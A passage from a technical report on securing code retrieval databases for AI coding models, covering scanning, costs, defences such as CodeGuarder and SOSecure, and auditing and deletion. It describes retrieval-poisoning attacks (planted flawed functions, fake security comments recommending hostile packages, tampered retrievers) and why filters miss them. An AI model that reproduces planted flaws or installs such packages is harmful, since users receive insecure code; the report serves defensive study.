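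PHP is decades old and many people have examined its code, so these findings are strong evidence that current models can find flaws that human reviewers and older tools have missed. They don't show what a routine scan would find, because security experts directed the work. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, the AI-assisted researchers spent two weeks turning a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers into working attacks.

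The same kind of audit also works on less prominent software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that a joint programme with OpenAI found hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects in its first week. It warns that maintainers have to separate real flaws from "plausible-sounding false positives". A database builder has the same problem on a larger scale and knows the code less well than its maintainers.

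The PHP case also gives builders a reason to repeat old scans. A database that copied PHP's source code before 21 October contains both flaws, and a scan for known vulnerabilities could not have found them at the time. The flaws are in PHP itself, not in scripts written in PHP, so deleting those scripts would not help.

### Entries that don't compile

Most entries in a retrieval database are not complete programs. SpotBugs analyses compiled Java, so it can't process a function without the other code needed to compile it. Semgrep needs only code that it can parse, but it can't trace data from a source to a sink if the two are in different entries. A builder who has the whole repository should therefore scan it before splitting it, and record each warning with the entries that contain the flagged lines.

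Isolated snippets, such as Stack Overflow posts, have no repository to scan, so language models are the main option for screening them. Stack Overflow posts made up more than nine in ten documents in the collection that Wang and colleagues assembled.

Some researchers are building detectors for incomplete code. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, note that most trained detectors learn from complete functions or programs, while human experts can often recognise a flaw after reading 40–60% of the code. Their model splits code into steps, usually at blank lines, and gives each step a score *r* from −1 (vulnerable) to 1 (safe), based on that step and everything before it. It then combines the scores, with more weight on the risky steps:

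$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

The constant τ controls how strongly the riskiest steps dominate the overall score. Suppose a download function has three harmless steps that score 0.9 each and a fourth, which opens the unchecked path, that scores −0.6. A simple average gives 0.53, which looks safe. With τ = 0.5, the formula gives −0.41, so the one dangerous step makes the whole function look vulnerable.

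Yu and colleagues report that their model outperforms earlier detectors on both partial and complete code, but their partial code always starts at the beginning. A sliding window can start in the middle of a function, after the line where the untrusted input enters, and the model would then lack the context it learned to use.

### What a scan costs

Signature matching, version matching and package checks need only ordinary computers, but review by language models can be expensive. RepoAudit, a research tool, has a model trace many paths through the code. In the study by Li, Jiang and colleagues, scanning one project with it cost $1,248, at prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

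Reading entries one at a time is much cheaper. At those prices, a million 500-token entries with a 100-token verdict on each would cost $1,500 for input and $1,500 for output. If the model reasoned at length before answering and produced 1,000 tokens of output per entry, the total would rise to $16,500.

Searching whole repositories can cost about the same. In the benchmark by Priyanshu and colleagues, 500 single-repository searches cost $141 with GPT-5.5 at its highest effort and $12.50 with GLM-5.2. If a repository yields 1,000 entries, GPT-5.5 would cover a million entries for about $280. But each search looked for only one type of weakness, so searching for ten types would cost about $2,800.

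A builder could save money by running a static analyser first and passing only the flagged code to the language model. This works well for secrets because the first stage can have high recall. For vulnerable code, it would discard most of the flaws before they reached the model. CodeQL missed two thirds of the path traversal flaws in the Java test, and the model could not recover those.

A better first stage is a simple search for dangerous operations, such as opening a file, running a system command or building a database query. It would select both versions of the log-download function for the model to tell apart. If 5% of entries contained such an operation, the cost of the review would fall from $3,000 to $150. The search would miss some flaws caused by missing code, such as a function that never checks whether the user has permission. Builders who want to catch those have to pay for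 a full review of at least the web and account-management code.

### Losing good examples

Deleting every flagged entry also removes safe code. Like the planted log-download function, the safe one takes a file name from an untrusted user and opens a file, so a crude scanner will flag both. Programmers need the safe version as an example. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, agents wrote more secure code when the existing applications were secure, so deleting good examples can make the output less secure.

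In the second test by Priyanshu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort flagged files in 72% of repositories after the developers had repaired the flaw. Those files may include the repaired code, which contains the check that a new program should copy.

Some static analysers produce far more alarms than a builder could review. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings about possible missing values in a single multimedia project, GPAC. About three quarters of them concerned functions that, by the developers' convention, never return a missing value.

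Dropping everything suspicious would be especially wasteful for agent skills. ClawHub rated 25,504 of its 67,453 skills (38%) as suspicious. Most of these warnings matched alarms from SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that examines what a skill's instructions would let an agent do. Koc and colleagues stress that such an alarm often means a skill has a lot of power, not that anyone has abused it. A deployment tool, for example, needs that power to be useful.

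Requiring two scanners to agree would reduce false alarms, but it works badly when the scanners look for different things. In the ClawHub data, 82% of the flagged skills had been flagged by only one scanner. SkillSpector flagged 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, so a rule that required both SkillSpector and VirusTotal to flag a skill would have caught at most 14 of them.

The response to an alarm should depend on its kind. A match with a reliable malware signature justifies deletion, since few people need that file as an example. If an entry has a known flaw with a published fix, the builder can replace it with the repaired version. A static analyser's warning justifies a second review, ideally with the rest of the repository available. Some entries, such as security lessons and test cases for scanners, are vulnerable on purpose. These can be useful, but a retriever may return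 the faulty code without the explanation, so a database used for writing new code should leave them out unless each entry also contains the corrected version.

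## Defences when code is retrieved and generated

Even careful scanning misses some entries. An agent that fetches code from live pages or searches a project folder has no indexing step, so usually nobody has scanned what it finds. The remaining defences act after the request arrives. They can change which examples the system picks, filter the retrieved text, add security advice to the prompt or check the finished program.

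### Skipping the closest match

Lin and colleagues suggested that systems should not always take the closest match, because vulnerability rates rose with the similarity between example and request. They did not test the idea, and much of the rise occurred because they had chosen flawed functions to match the requests. Accidental flaws in public code are not linked to the request in this way, so the second-best match is probably about as likely to contain one as the best.

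Planted entries match the request but don't have to rank first. The attack in CodePoisonRAG needed only a place in the top three. If a system picks one of the top five matches at random and one of them is planted, it picks the planted entry 20% of the time. With three planted entries in the top five, it picks one of them 60% of the time.

The loss in quality depends on how good the other matches are. In the toy database described earlier, a system that skipped the log-download function would give the model the attachment function, which contains nothing about log folders. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the keyword retriever usually returned poor examples, and programs written from its results scored less than half as high for similarity to the correct function as those written with the dense retriever. That difference is a rough upper limit on the loss.

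Skipping the closest match does the least harm when there are many good examples, but planted entries rarely rank high in those cases anyway. They are most likely to rank high for an obscure library, where there may be no other good match.

Limiting the number of examples from any one repository or account is a less demanding defence. This would have hampered the ImportSnare attack, which used many planted documents at once. An attacker with many accounts could still get around it.

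### Filtering the retrieved text

Another option is to examine the retrieved text before the model receives it. Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, describe a filter for systems that answer factual questions. A language model first extracts each document's entities, its purpose and the relations between the entities. The filter then works in two stages:

1. **Before the search**, it groups documents by their embeddings and flags those packed tightly around the centre of a group, because attackers often write several similar documents for one question. It also compares each document's entities and relations with those of ten documents that the researchers had checked by hand. It removes a document only if both tests flag it.
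2. **After the search**, a language model judges whether each retrieved document fits the question, agrees with the other documents and agrees with what the model learned in training. It discards any that fail.

With GPT-4o and the heaviest poisoning on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the filter cut the attack success rate from 82% to 2% and raised accuracy from 12% to 84%. An older filter, TrustRAG, did almost as well, with an attack success rate of 3% and accuracy of 81%.

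Much of this method doesn't carry over to code. The first stage relies on attackers planting several similar documents, but Gadey and colleagues planted one entry per task. A single entry forms no tight group, so the first test would probably not flag it, and it would then survive regardless of the second test's result. Public code also contains many legitimate copies that do form tight groups.

Comparing entities and relations would not help much either. A false claim in prose often has little connection to the text around it, but the planted log-download function handles the same file name, folder and log as the safe one. Two functions also do not contradict each other just because one lacks a check.

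The comparison with the model's own knowledge is more promising, because a model that knows about path traversal can flag an unchecked file name. The second stage also contributed more to the defence than the first in the original tests. With a smaller model, Mistral-12B, the attack success rate on HotpotQA was 8% with both stages, 25% without the first and 56% without the second.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that many filters assume poisoned text looks abnormal, while attackers increasingly write text that reads naturally and fits its surroundings. Of the 64 attack studies it reviewed, 42 mainly concerned material planted before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence studies mainly concerned that stage.

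Filters that look for statistical oddities are also unreliable when only a few entries have been planted. Li and colleagues tested such filters against their own attack, which tampers with the retriever, and against two older attacks. With only ten functions planted, the filters could not reliably detect any of the three.

### Screening code that an agent fetches live

When an agent searches the web or a project folder, the scanners described in the previous section can check each piece of text as it arrives. Secret detection, hidden-character removal and package checks are fast enough to run every time. They also benefit because the agent often fetches a whole file, which they can process before it is split.

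Review by a language model costs more. At the prices used earlier, reviewing ten 500-token examples with a 100-token verdict on each costs about 3 cents per request. A million requests would cost $30,000, ten times as much as reviewing a million stored entries once. The operator can reduce this cost by storing each verdict with a hash of the text, so the model reviews a popular file only once. The stored verdicts need an expiry date, since a later model may find flaws that an earlier one missed.

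An operator can also limit where the agent searches. A list of approved documentation sites, or a stored copy of the web like the one Codex uses by default, makes the agent less likely to find a page an attacker has just published. Neither protects against flawed code on an approved site.

### How CodeGuarder works

*Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025; Bo Lin also led the earlier poisoning study) adds security advice alongside the retrieved examples, which it leaves unchanged. The system, CodeGuarder, has a second database that contains only security knowledge. To build it, the researchers gave a language model, DeepSeek-V3, the flaws and repairs in ReposVul. For each flaw, the model described what the code does, why it was vulnerable and how the developers fixed it, with short code examples. This produced about 15,000 entries.

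The retriever uses the description of what the code does to match a programmer's request to a relevant CVE, because the request and the CVE's own text share few words or ideas. For example, a programmer asks for a function that copies a string, while the CVE describes a buffer overflow.

When a request arrives, CodeGuarder takes four steps:

1. **Split the request.** A language model breaks it into smaller tasks. For the log download, these might be reading the file name, building the path, opening the file and sending it to the browser.
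2. **Fetch security knowledge.** For each small task, a dense retriever finds the two entries whose descriptions are most similar.
3. **Re-rank.** Each entry receives a weight *w* equal to how often its type of flaw occurs in code written by language models, according to an earlier study. The weight of a small task *q* is the sum over the set *S* of entries fetched for it, and CodeGuarder keeps the five tasks with the highest totals:

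$$W_q=\sum_{s\in S_q} w_s$$

4. **Add it to the prompt.** The model receives the request and the ordinary code examples as before, followed by each remaining task with its likely flaws and their repairs.

In one example, GPT-4o copied a retrieved function's use of `sprintf`, a C function that writes text into memory without checking the available space. When the prompt also contained a warning about `sprintf`, GPT-4o used the safer `snprintf`.

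The weights in step 3 suit C programs better than web applications. Missing-value errors (null pointers) have a weight of 0.40 and buffer overflows 0.26, but path traversal isn't listed, so it gets the default of 0.01. In the log-download example, two path traversal entries would give the path-building task a total weight of 0.02, while a task with two null-pointer entries would get 0.80. If the request splits into more than five tasks, CodeGuarder could drop the advice that matters most.

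### What CodeGuarder achieved

Lin, Wang and colleagues tested four models on CyberSecEval, a benchmark of coding tasks that can easily lead to security flaws. They used static analysis rules to judge whether the programs were secure. The improvements of 20%, 32% and 22% in the abstract are relative to the starting rates. The table shows the share of programs judged secure, averaged over models and languages.

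| Database | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 61% | 73% |
| Five flawed functions added for each request | 51% | 67% |
| Flawed functions added without knowledge of the requests | 60% | 73% |

The last row is weak evidence of resistance to poisoning, because the attack had almost no effect even without a defence. The second row is a better test, because the attack did harm the undefended system. CodeGuarder more than offset that damage, although the defended system still did 7 points worse with the poisoned database than with the clean one.

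Scores on tests of whether programs worked stayed the same or rose slightly. With a clean database, CodeGuarder also raised the share of secure code from 55% to 64% in four languages that its stored knowledge did not cover. Some security advice, such as avoiding predictable random numbers, applies in almost any language.

Splitting the request had the largest effect. With DeepSeek-V3 and a clean database, removing this step, which also disables re-ranking, lowered the share of secure code from 76% to 69%. Removing only the re-ranking lowered it to 74%.

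CodeGuarder's results varied widely by type of flaw. For DeepSeek-V3, it prevented 89% of access outside a memory block (CWE-119), 44% of command injection and 36% of SQL injection, but only 8% of path traversal flaws, the kind in the log-download function. The low default weight can't fully explain this, because command injection gets the same weight. The researchers suggest that their knowledge base needs better coverage of such cases.

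The static analysis rules probably favour this kind of defence, because they look for known dangerous patterns and much of the advice tells the model to avoid the same patterns. The researchers report that 96% of the detector's alarms are correct, but they don't report its recall, so it is unclear how many flaws it misses.

### CodeGuarder against planted entries

Gadey and colleagues then ran CodePoisonRAG against a system protected by CodeGuarder. The table shows how many of the 85 attacks succeeded, and how many of the ten that involved path traversal did.

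| Model | All, undefended | All, with CodeGuarder | Path traversal, undefended | Path traversal, with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 68 | 34 | 7 | 2 |
| Code Llama (13B) | 79 | 60 | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16B) | 68 | 51 | 10 | 9 |

CodeGuarder halved the number of successful attacks with Qwen and cut it by about a quarter with the other two models. The planted entries still reached the model almost every time (84 of 85 in the results for Code Llama) because CodeGuarder adds text and removes nothing. The model received both a flawed example and advice against the flaw, and often followed the example. Even with CodeGuarder, the planted entries led Code Llama to write more than twice as many flawed programs as the 25 it wrote with clean examples and no defence.

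The drop doesn't depend on the choice of AI judge. For the Qwen programs, a second judge counted 85 successful attacks without CodeGuarder and 52 with it. These totals are much higher than the main judge's, but under both judges CodeGuarder prevented 33 or 34 attacks.

Qwen probably benefited most because it is the newest of the three and follows instructions better. Lin, Wang and colleagues also saw larger gains with their two largest models. Current large models might therefore do even better, but neither study tested one.

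The test may also overstate how well CodeGuarder works. Gadey and colleagues built their planted entries from repaired functions in ReposVul, the source of CodeGuarder's published knowledge base. If they used that knowledge base unchanged, CodeGuarder's advice could include the repair that the attacker had undone. The advice would be less specific for planted code from outside ReposVul.

CodeGuarder increased the average request from 1,238 to 2,236 tokens and from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds. That overhead is acceptable when generating a function that handles untrusted files, but the extra four seconds would annoy someone waiting for a line of code to complete.

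### RESCUE and SOSecure

*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) also retrieves security knowledge but condenses it first. Shi and Zhang grouped 704 public vulnerabilities and their fixes by CWE type and had GPT-4o summarise each group into guidelines and typical causes. One guideline is to replace `yaml.load()`, a Python function that can run code hidden in a settings file, with `yaml.safe_load()`. They also cut each example down to the lines that affect the repair, so that unrelated code doesn't affect the model's output.

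RESCUE searches with more than the request. The model first writes a draft program and an analysis of what could go wrong. RESCUE compares the analysis with the known causes of each weakness, and the draft's function calls with those in past flaws. It combines the two rankings as follows:

$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_i V_i(d)\cdot\frac{1}{r_i(d)+60}$$

*r*ᵢ is the rank of weakness *d* on list *i*. *V*ᵢ is 1 if *d* is in the top ten and its similarity passes a threshold, and otherwise 0. A weakness ranked first on both lists scores 2/61. One that qualifies on neither scores 0, so an ordinary request, such as sorting a list, should bring in no security advice. RESCUE then searches the selected weaknesses for the best code example in the same way, but adds a third ranking by similarity to the draft.

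Shi and Zhang counted a program as a success only if it passed both its tests and CodeQL's security checks. A program that does nothing can pass security checks alone, and one rival method had a higher security score than RESCUE but the lowest score for working code. On the combined measure, RESCUE beat the next best of five methods by an average of 4.8 percentage points across six models. The comparison didn't include CodeGuarder, and none of the benchmarks involved a poisoned database.

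*SEEK* (2026) criticises both systems for searching by similarity among largely unconnected pieces of knowledge. The criticism fits CodeGuarder better than RESCUE, which at least chooses the type of weakness before looking for an example.

*SOSecure* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2025) is applied after the model has written a program. It uses a collection of Stack Overflow answers that each have at least one comment containing a security term such as "vulnerable". A keyword retriever finds answers whose code resembles the new program. The model is given these answers and their comments, and either revises the program or leaves it unchanged. This suits agents that fetch code live, because the method doesn't depend on where a flaw came from.

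The table shows the share of flaws that GPT-4o mini repaired, according to CodeQL. The first two counts of flawed programs are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Test set (Python) | Flawed programs | Plain request to review | Review with the CWE number | SOSecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLM | 53 | 49% | 58% | 72% |
| LLMSecEval | 23 | 57% | 70% | 91% |
| LMSys | 240 | 38% | 46% | 97% |

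The 97% figure should be read with caution because 188 of the 240 programs in the LMSys set, which comes from real chatbot conversations, had the same type of flaw (CWE-94). Many of them probably just left the web framework Flask in debug mode, which the researchers describe as a frequent pattern. SOSecure repaired all 188, while a plain review repaired 68. For path traversal, SOSecure repaired 5 of 12 flaws across all the test sets, including one in C, and a plain review repaired 1.

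Code that passes CodeQL can also still be unsafe. In the paper's leading example, a web page ran any command that a visitor sent. A comment warned against passing commands to a shell, and the revised program split the command into words and ran it without a shell. CodeQL no longer flagged the code, but a visitor could still run any program on the server. In another case, SOSecure did fix the vulnerability, by adding a list of permitted commands.

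### Where the security advice comes from

All three systems take their advice from public sources. CodeGuarder and RESCUE use published vulnerability fixes, and SOSecure uses Stack Overflow comments. Some of this advice is outdated. SOSecure once retrieved a comment recommending TLSv1, a version of the web's encryption standard now considered insecure, and the revised program still allowed that version.

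An attacker could plant advice as well as code. In ImportSnare, the comment that recommends a hostile package is written as security advice, and a Stack Overflow comment calling the genuine package "vulnerable" would contain the kind of word SOSecure searches for. None of the three studies tested such an attack. Faking a vulnerability fix is harder, since it normally needs a CVE and a change that a real project accepted.

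Security knowledge is much easier to check than a code database. RESCUE's guidelines come from just 704 fixes, with one summary for each type of weakness, so a security engineer could read them all. A builder should keep this knowledge in a separate store that takes nothing directly from the public web.

### Checks on the finished program

The simplest check on the output is to scan it for secrets. The system still has the retrieved entries at this point, so it can also search the new program for any suspicious string that occurs in them. This would catch a password copied from an old log-download script even if the scan alone was inconclusive.

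Static analysis works better here than on isolated entries, because the analyser can examine the whole project, including functions such as `securityCheck`. False alarms are also less of a burden, since each scan covers one program instead of millions of entries. But CodeQL found only a third of the path traversal flaws in the Java test, so a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Shi and Zhang warn that if a tool sends its findings back to the model for repair and also grades the result, the score will be too high. A team that uses one analyser during generation should use a different one for the final check.

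Asking a model to review the program in a separate request takes little extra compute, and it works better than relying on the model to point out flaws unprompted. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested recognised most of their own flaws when asked, but rarely mentioned them otherwise. A fresh model that hasn't received the retrieved examples may do better still, because nothing in its prompt presents the flawed pattern as normal.

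Ordinary tests don't help much with security. The planted log-download function would pass them because it returns every log correctly. A useful test requests `../../../etc/passwd` and passes only if the function refuses. Models can write such tests, but a model that omitted the check may also omit the test for it. Keeping a fixed set of hostile inputs for each dangerous operation, such as opening a file or running a command, and running them on any new code that uses the operation is safer.

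Human reviewers have limited attention. The system can help by marking the lines that open files, run commands or query databases, and by showing the retrieved examples and their sources next to the generated code. Reviewers can then see if the new program lacks a check that one of the examples has.

Reviewing the code isn't enough to stop a hostile package, because the package can run as soon as someone installs it, and an agent may install packages and run its own programs long before anyone reads the code. The agent should therefore ask for approval before adding a package that the project doesn't already use, and work in an isolated environment that contains no real passwords or keys.

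## Auditing a database and removing entries

Builders learn of some problems only after copying, scanning and indexing the code. Developers publish a fix, an owner reports a leaked file, or a better scanner finds a flaw that the old one missed. Builders then have to find every affected entry, and how long that takes depends on what they recorded when they collected the code.

### What to record for each entry

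| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Repository, file path and commit | Look up CVEs and check for later fixes |
| Hash of the file and of the entry | Find exact copies and detect changes |
| Author and account | Give credit, and find other material from the same attacker |
| Date of the commit and date of copying | Check whether a leak or attack was live when the builder copied the file |
| Licence, and how the builder determined it | Decide who may use the code |
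| Scan results, with the tool, version and date | Decide what to scan again when a tool improves |
| Position in the original file | Find the other entries from that file |

A file's recorded licence is often inferred. Lozhkov and colleagues had licence information for only about 3% of the repositories in The Stack v2. For the rest, a program searched for licence files and applied each licence to the files in the same part of the repository.

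A builder who learns of CVE-2026-25069, a flaw in the log functions of Pironman Dashboard, can search the database's records for that repository and find the entries from version 1.3.13 or earlier. They can then search for the same file hashes to find exact copies in other projects. They should also check the system's retrieval logs for requests that received any of these entries, because programs written for those requests may have the same flaw. Without retrieval logs, the builder can delete the entries but can't tell which users to warn.

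If an attacker planted the entry, the builder should also look up everything else from the same account. This search fails against an attacker who uses a new account for each entry.

Someone with access to the records could also alter them to hide an attack. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand address this in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). They recommend a cryptographically signed database in which people can add records but can't change old ones. One way to build it is a hash chain, in which the hash of each record *r* also depends on the hash before it:

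$$h_i=H(r_i,\,h_{i-1})$$

If someone alters record 500, its hash changes and so does every later one. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change.

A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from agencies in eight countries, warns that such checks don't cover changes made before publication. A planted function that an attacker published will pass every hash check.

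Authors' names are personal data, and the law may require a builder to erase them. They should therefore go in a separate table that the builder can edit, with only a reference number in the permanent record.

### Snapshots and continuous updates

The Stack v2 is a snapshot of Software Heritage's archive as of 6 September 2023. Lozhkov and colleagues kept only the latest version of each repository's main branch, which left out passwords that developers had already overwritten. But a database filled from it today contains code more than three years old, without the fixes developers have published since.

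The NSA describes two attacks on datasets collected from the web. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so nobody has time to reverse the edit before it is copied. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month, and researchers estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of it this way. In split-view poisoning, the attacker targets a dataset that lists web addresses instead of storing the content, then buys expired domains on the list and replaces what is there. This can cost as little as $60.

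A code dataset that lists repository names has the same weakness if a stranger can take over an abandoned name. A list of Git commit identifiers is much safer because Git computes each identifier from the commit's contents, so the builder can check that the two match.

Continuous updates have different weaknesses:

| Event | Fixed snapshot | Continuous updates |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker plants code just before the copy, and maintainers soon remove it | Keeps the planted code | Drop it at the next update |
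| An attacker takes over a trusted project after the copy | Not affected | Copy the planted code, perhaps within hours |
| An owner publishes a secret and deletes it two days later | Rarely copies it, but then keeps it | Almost always copy it, then drop it |
| Developers fix a flaw | Keeps the flawed version | Copy the fix |

A builder who takes one snapshot a month has about a 7% chance of copying a file that was public for two days. One who checks every hour will almost certainly copy it, and the retriever can return it until the next update.

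The safest arrangement is for the builder to remove deleted files at once but hold new material for a week or two before indexing it. NCSC-NZ recommends keeping outside data on an isolated system until automated tests have checked it. The waiting period also gives maintainers time to notice malicious changes, though some may still go unnoticed. When developers fix a flaw, the builder can withhold the old version immediately and put the new one through the same waiting period.

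Update programs that fetch only new and changed files never remove the entries of a repository that disappears. The builder should withhold those entries as soon as the repository goes missing, and delete them if it is still missing after several checks.

### What a random audit can establish

A reviewer can inspect a random sample of entries. If a share *p* of the database is poisoned, the probability that a sample of *n* entries contains at least one poisoned entry is

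$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

In the CodePoisonRAG experiment, 0.7% of entries were poisoned. For a 95% probability, the reviewer needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.007)}\approx 427$$

At five minutes per entry, this takes about 36 hours.

If an attacker plants a single entry among 12,053 clean ones, the reviewer has to inspect 95% of the database, or 11,452 entries, to have a 95% chance of including it. That takes about 950 hours. For *k* planted entries in a database of *N*, the share to inspect is approximately

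$$\frac{n}{N}\approx 1-0.05^{1/k}$$

| Planted entries | Share to inspect | In 12,000 entries | In 25 million entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 11,400 | 24 million |
| 10 | 26% | 3,100 | 6.5 million |
| 85 | 3.5% | 420 | 870,000 |

(The 420 is slightly below 427 because this formula excludes repeat draws.) An attacker who needs only a few entries is therefore much harder to catch in a large database.

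These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every poisoned entry. A reviewer who recognises half of them needs a sample of 855 instead of 427. If there is only one poisoned entry, the same reviewer has a 50% chance of catching it even after reading the whole database. Poisoned entries can be hard to recognise, as the planted log-download function shows.

If a reviewer finds no problems in a sample of *n* entries, then with 95% confidence, less than about 3/*n* of all entries have a problem the reviewer would recognise. For a sample of 427, that limit is about 0.7%, which could still be 70,000 entries in a database of 10 million.

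Random audits are useful for finding common faults, such as wrong licences and missing provenance, and types of problem that no scanner has a rule for. They are poor at finding rare faults. In the earlier example, a secret detector missed 2,000 secrets in a database of 10 million entries. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged entries would have only an 18% chance of including any of them.

A language model can read every entry, which avoids the sampling problem. At the prices used earlier, reviewing 12,054 entries would cost about $36. People can then use random samples to estimate how often the model misses common flaws, but the samples will probably not include rare attacks that the model misses.

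### Targeted audits

A reviewer can find more by choosing where to look, for example by starting with the entries that the system retrieves unusually often, since these affect the most programs. Some attacks also depend on frequent retrieval. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a tampered retriever favoured ten planted functions whenever a request contained a particular common word. Their results imply that over 1,000 requests, each planted function would appear in the top ten at least three to five times on average, compared with about 0.45 times for the average entry in that database.

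Useful functions are also retrieved often, so a high count only justifies a closer look. This audit would miss an entry written for one rare request, as in CodePoisonRAG. The builder can look for such entries by writing requests about obscure libraries and dangerous operations, such as serving files, and inspecting what the retriever returns.

New sources also deserve more attention. Suppose an attacker plants ten entries through a new repository that supplies 200. A reviewer who samples only that repository needs about 51 entries for a 95% chance of including a planted one. Sampling from the whole database of 12,000 entries would take about 3,100.

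To measure how well the screening works, the builder can insert invented keys into copies of ordinary files, run the normal scan and count how many remain. If the scan removes 180 of 200, its recall for keys of that kind is probably between 85% and 93%. The result doesn't apply to kinds of secret that the builder didn't think of, such as a passphrase described in a sentence. The builder should keep a list of the invented keys in order to remove them all afterwards.

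A decoy key, like those Truffle Security published, can also reveal theft. The builder puts it in an entry that no ordinary request should retrieve. If someone uses the key, they have probably copied part of the database.

### Deleting an entry

Suppose the owner of the log-download script reports that it contains a working password. The owner should revoke the password straight away, because the builder may need days to delete every copy. The builder then has to do the following:

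1. Withhold the entry from search results at once, before investigating further.
2. Delete the entry and any others from the same file that contain the password. A sliding window may have put it in several.
3. Search the whole database for the exact password, the file's hash and near-duplicates of the file.
4. Delete the embeddings and everything else that programs derived from the text, such as the keyword index, summaries and generated descriptions. Some vector indexes only mark an embedding as deleted, and it stays on disk until the next rebuild.
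5. Clear the caches, including stored search results and answers.
6. Deal with the backups. If the builder can't edit them, they need a list of deletions to apply whenever they restore one.
7. Remove the password from logs of prompts, answers and errors.
8. Warn anyone who received the entry or a copy of the database.
9. Add the file to a block list so that the next update doesn't bring it back.
10. Repeat the original request and search for the password again, including in a restored backup.

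Builders often forget data derived from the original records, such as embeddings and logs. SecureFlag's *Understanding GenAI Data Security Risks* (2026) warns that many organisations track only the original record, so a deleted customer record can still be found through its embedding. It also describes an incident in which engineers turned on debug mode to investigate an unstable agent and captured access tokens and customer data in the logs.

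Retrieval logs are easier to clean if they contain only entry numbers, because deleting an entry then removes its text while the log still shows which requests received it. A block list should store a hash of each password instead of the password itself, and the hash should depend on a secret key that the builder stores elsewhere. If the hashes didn't depend on a key, someone who stole the list could guess common passwords and compare hashes.

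#### Near-duplicates

BigCode's method for finding near-duplicates compares runs of five consecutive words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of such runs in two files, their similarity is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The method treats files as duplicates if their similarity is about 0.7 or more. A 100-word function has 96 runs of five consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of those runs, so the two versions share 91 of 101 different runs and have a similarity of 0.90. The search will therefore find a copy of the script with a different password.

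Near-duplicate detection may treat a flawed function and its repaired version as duplicates. A database builder can delete near-duplicates of a leaked private file automatically, but should review near-duplicates of a flawed function, because some may contain the check it lacks.

Removing duplicates during collection can also do harm. Lozhkov and colleagues kept one file from each group of similar files, preferring repositories with more stars and forks. An attacker who copied a project, added a flaw in one line and faked enough stars could get the flawed copy kept and the original dropped. The builder can reduce this risk by comparing the versions before choosing one, and should record every repository in which the file appeared. Without that record, someone who asks for the file's removal may not find their repository listed.

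### Opt-outs

*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes a website called "Am I in The Stack", where developers can look up their repositories and request their removal from The Stack with two clicks. The site checks that the person's GitHub username matches the repository owner's. BigCode stores each approved request so that the code stays out of future versions.

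For The Stack v2, developers had until 20 November 2023 to opt out. Lozhkov and colleagues then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. These contained 22,066 source files, about 0.003% of the dataset.

Many developers probably never heard of the option to opt out, which BigCode announced mainly on social media, so the low number doesn't mean that nearly everyone was content. In interviews and workshops with about 50 people, most felt neutral or positive about the use of their openly licensed code, and nobody interviewed wanted to opt out. But the participants came from organisations and events with an interest in open data, so they may not be typical. People who did opt out gave several reasons, including personal information in their code, the lack of payment and fear of legal liability.

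Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the opt-out process has difficulty with copies. Open licences allow anyone to copy code into another repository, and removing the owner's repository leaves those copies in the dataset. Figures from Jahanshahi and Mockus imply that The Stack v2 lists about one file in ten under a project other than the one that first published it. Those files would stay in the dataset after their original publisher opted out if the builder removed files only by repository name.

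Searching by hash would find exact copies, but a builder also has to decide whether to delete them. If a file contains a password or personal data, the builder should delete every copy. If the owner doesn't want AI companies to use their code, deleting the copies from other people's projects is harder to justify, since the licence allowed them.

The form also doesn't work for people who never owned the repository. When a contractor posts an employer's private code, only the contractor can use the opt-out button, so the employer has to email BigCode.

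Opt-outs from The Stack v2 covered source code, issues and proposed changes, but not software documentation or Stack Overflow posts, so the collection could still have included documentation for an opted-out developer's project.

Removing entries from the dataset doesn't remove them from copies already downloaded, and people had downloaded it 50,200 times by May 2023. Its terms required users to switch to the latest version, and BigCode planned a new one every three months, but Hughes and colleagues don't describe any way to check that users update.

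### What official guidance asks for

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security advice, maintains a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025) covers retrieval databases. It recommends:

- access controls that prevent one group of users from retrieving another group's data
- accepting data only from trusted and verified sources
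- regular audits for hidden codes and poisoning
- detailed retrieval logs that nobody can change

OWASP's guidance doesn't specify how often to audit a database or how many entries to check. The 2026 edition moved the risk from eighth to ninth place and left its scope unchanged, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

The NSA takes a stricter position on web data, advising organisations that can't check web-crawled datasets properly not to use them until better ways to establish trust exist. It also suggests trusting material only if it appears on many independent sites. This test works poorly for code because attackers can easily create many copies, and legitimate projects also copy flawed files, such as the old zlib code described earlier, which would pass.

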